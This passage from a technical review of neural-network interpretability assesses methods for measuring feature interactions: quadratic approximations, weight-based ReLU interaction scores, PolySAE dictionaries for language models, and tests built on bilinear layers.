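The approximation accounts for about 79 percent of the unit's variance. The coefficient 0.5 is the average slope of swish over the assumed inputs, so it changes with them. If x1 and x2 each average 1.5, the coefficient for x1 and x3 rises to about 1. If they average −1.5, it falls to about zero. The approximation's interaction matrix therefore depends on an assumed input distribution, while a bilinear layer's matrix does not.

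Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. Quadratic fits explained more than 95 percent of the variance in its outputs, even at the end of training. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the best linear fit got much worse while the quadratic fit barely changed, which suggests that the network was learning pair effects during that period.

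They also tested whether the original network uses the directions that the approximation identified. They removed the linear fit's most important input directions from every image. Removing four of the 784 dimensions cut the network's accuracy to below 50 percent, and removing ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence for the linear terms, but it doesn't test the interactions.

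The method has several limits:

- **Cost.** The exact quadratic fit for digit images would need a matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead calculated coefficients for standard normal inputs and then fine-tuned them on samples that imitated the digits.
- **Degree.** They consider degree 2 the practical maximum for large layers, so if a quadratic fits poorly, the method has little to offer.
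- **Scope.** The formulas also cover gated layers such as SwiGLU, but the experiments used only the small ReLU network. Transformers are left for future work.

A good quadratic fit can also hide a three-way product behind single-feature and pair effects, as happens when the three features average 1.

### An earlier attempt on ReLU weights

Before bilinear layers attracted this interest, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, tried to read interactions from ReLU networks. They proved that features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at a hidden unit. In a typical trained network every feature connects to every hidden unit, so the theorem doesn't rule out any interactions.

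They therefore added a score for each pair of features. For each unit in the first hidden layer, they multiply the smaller of the two features' absolute weights by an upper limit on how strongly the unit can affect the output. They compute this limit by multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. The pair's score is the sum of the results over the units.

On data from ten synthetic functions, the score ranked a true pair above a false one 92 percent of the time on average. Additive Groves, the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues, reached 87 percent. Tsang and colleagues note that one function strongly influenced their average.

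The score can be positive when two features don't interact and zero when they do. ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) equals x1 + x2, which has no interaction, but the pair scores 2 because the score uses absolute weights, which can't cancel. In ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1), the features do interact, but only in the second layer, so the pair scores zero.

Single-feature effects caused errors in practice too, because the networks often modelled them through shared hidden units. Giving each feature its own small network raised the ranking's accuracy from 85 to 99.6 percent on one function but lowered it from 98 to 70 percent on another.

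### Interactions among learned features

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions among a language model's internal features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds up its dictionary directions, while PolySAE also has terms for pairs and triples of features that are active together. In text about Starbucks, one of these pairs combines a feature for "star" with one for "coffee". An ordinary dictionary could represent Starbucks only with a separate feature or as the sum of the two.

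Across four language models, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Their individual features were about 8 percent better on average at identifying properties of a text, such as its topic or language.

The similar reconstruction quality raises doubt about what the interaction terms describe. If an additive dictionary and one with interactions fit the same activations equally well, the activations don't determine whether "Starbucks" is one feature or a product of two. PolySAE also takes only one layer's activations as input, not the weights that produced them or the later layers that use them. Two networks with the same activations at that layer would therefore give the same dictionary, even if they computed those activations differently.

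Koromilas and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the terms are meaningful. The strength of a pair's term correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two features occurred together, while the covariance of features in an ordinary dictionary correlated at 0.82, so PolySAE does not merely count co-occurrences. But all pairs share 64 interaction patterns, so a pair that never occurs together can still have a large term as a by-product. Many such by-products would also produce a low correlation.

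They then asked GPT-4o mini to rate how well each of 70,000 pairs matched the concept that its two features suggest, and 12 percent scored above 0.9. These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In the third test, researchers added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activations, which made it complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary dictionary's for 21 of 27 such concepts. However, the researchers added only the two single-feature directions, never the term for the pair, so the experiment shows that PolySAE learned useful directions but does not show that GPT-2 multiplies the features.

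The pair terms are therefore best read as describing the reconstruction. A direct test would remove one pair's term from the activations when both features are active and check whether the model loses the combined meaning but keeps each feature's separate meaning.

### What would justify trusting a method elsewhere

If a method gives wrong scores on a bilinear layer, there is little reason to trust it on ordinary networks, which are a harder test. Some of its faults will certainly carry over. For example, the conditional rule will report a false interaction wherever a network adds two correlated features, as it does for x1 + x2.

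Exact reading works less well in ordinary networks than in bilinear layers. In swish(x1 + x2)·x3, the second difference for x1 and x3 is 0.73 without x2 and 1.03 with it, whereas in a bilinear layer it doesn't depend on the other inputs. A method that sampled only one context would therefore be exact for the bilinear layer but misleading here.

Multiplicative networks built from stacked bilinear layers can provide harder tests, because they contain high-order interactions whose coefficients researchers can still calculate from the weights. The adjustable swish that Pearce and colleagues used would allow a gradual test in the other direction, away from bilinear layers. As β rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the three-way coefficient of the small unit rises from 0 to 0.12, 0.22 and 0.30. Researchers could raise β in a trained network in the same way and see where a method's errors begin to grow.

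Explanations with few features need no transfer, because researchers can check the estimates directly on the ordinary network. With 15 features, they can run all 32,768 combinations. They should do this on the kind of task they care about, since the replacement that worked worst on brackets gave the Shapley interaction index its best score on English.

Nobody can run every combination of hundreds of features, so the known answers used to test a method have to come from multiplicative networks. A method's accuracy on those networks is relevant to an ordinary network only if the two kinds of network have interactions of similar order, number and size. Researchers can check this on small groups of features in both networks, but that check could miss differences in interactions among many features.
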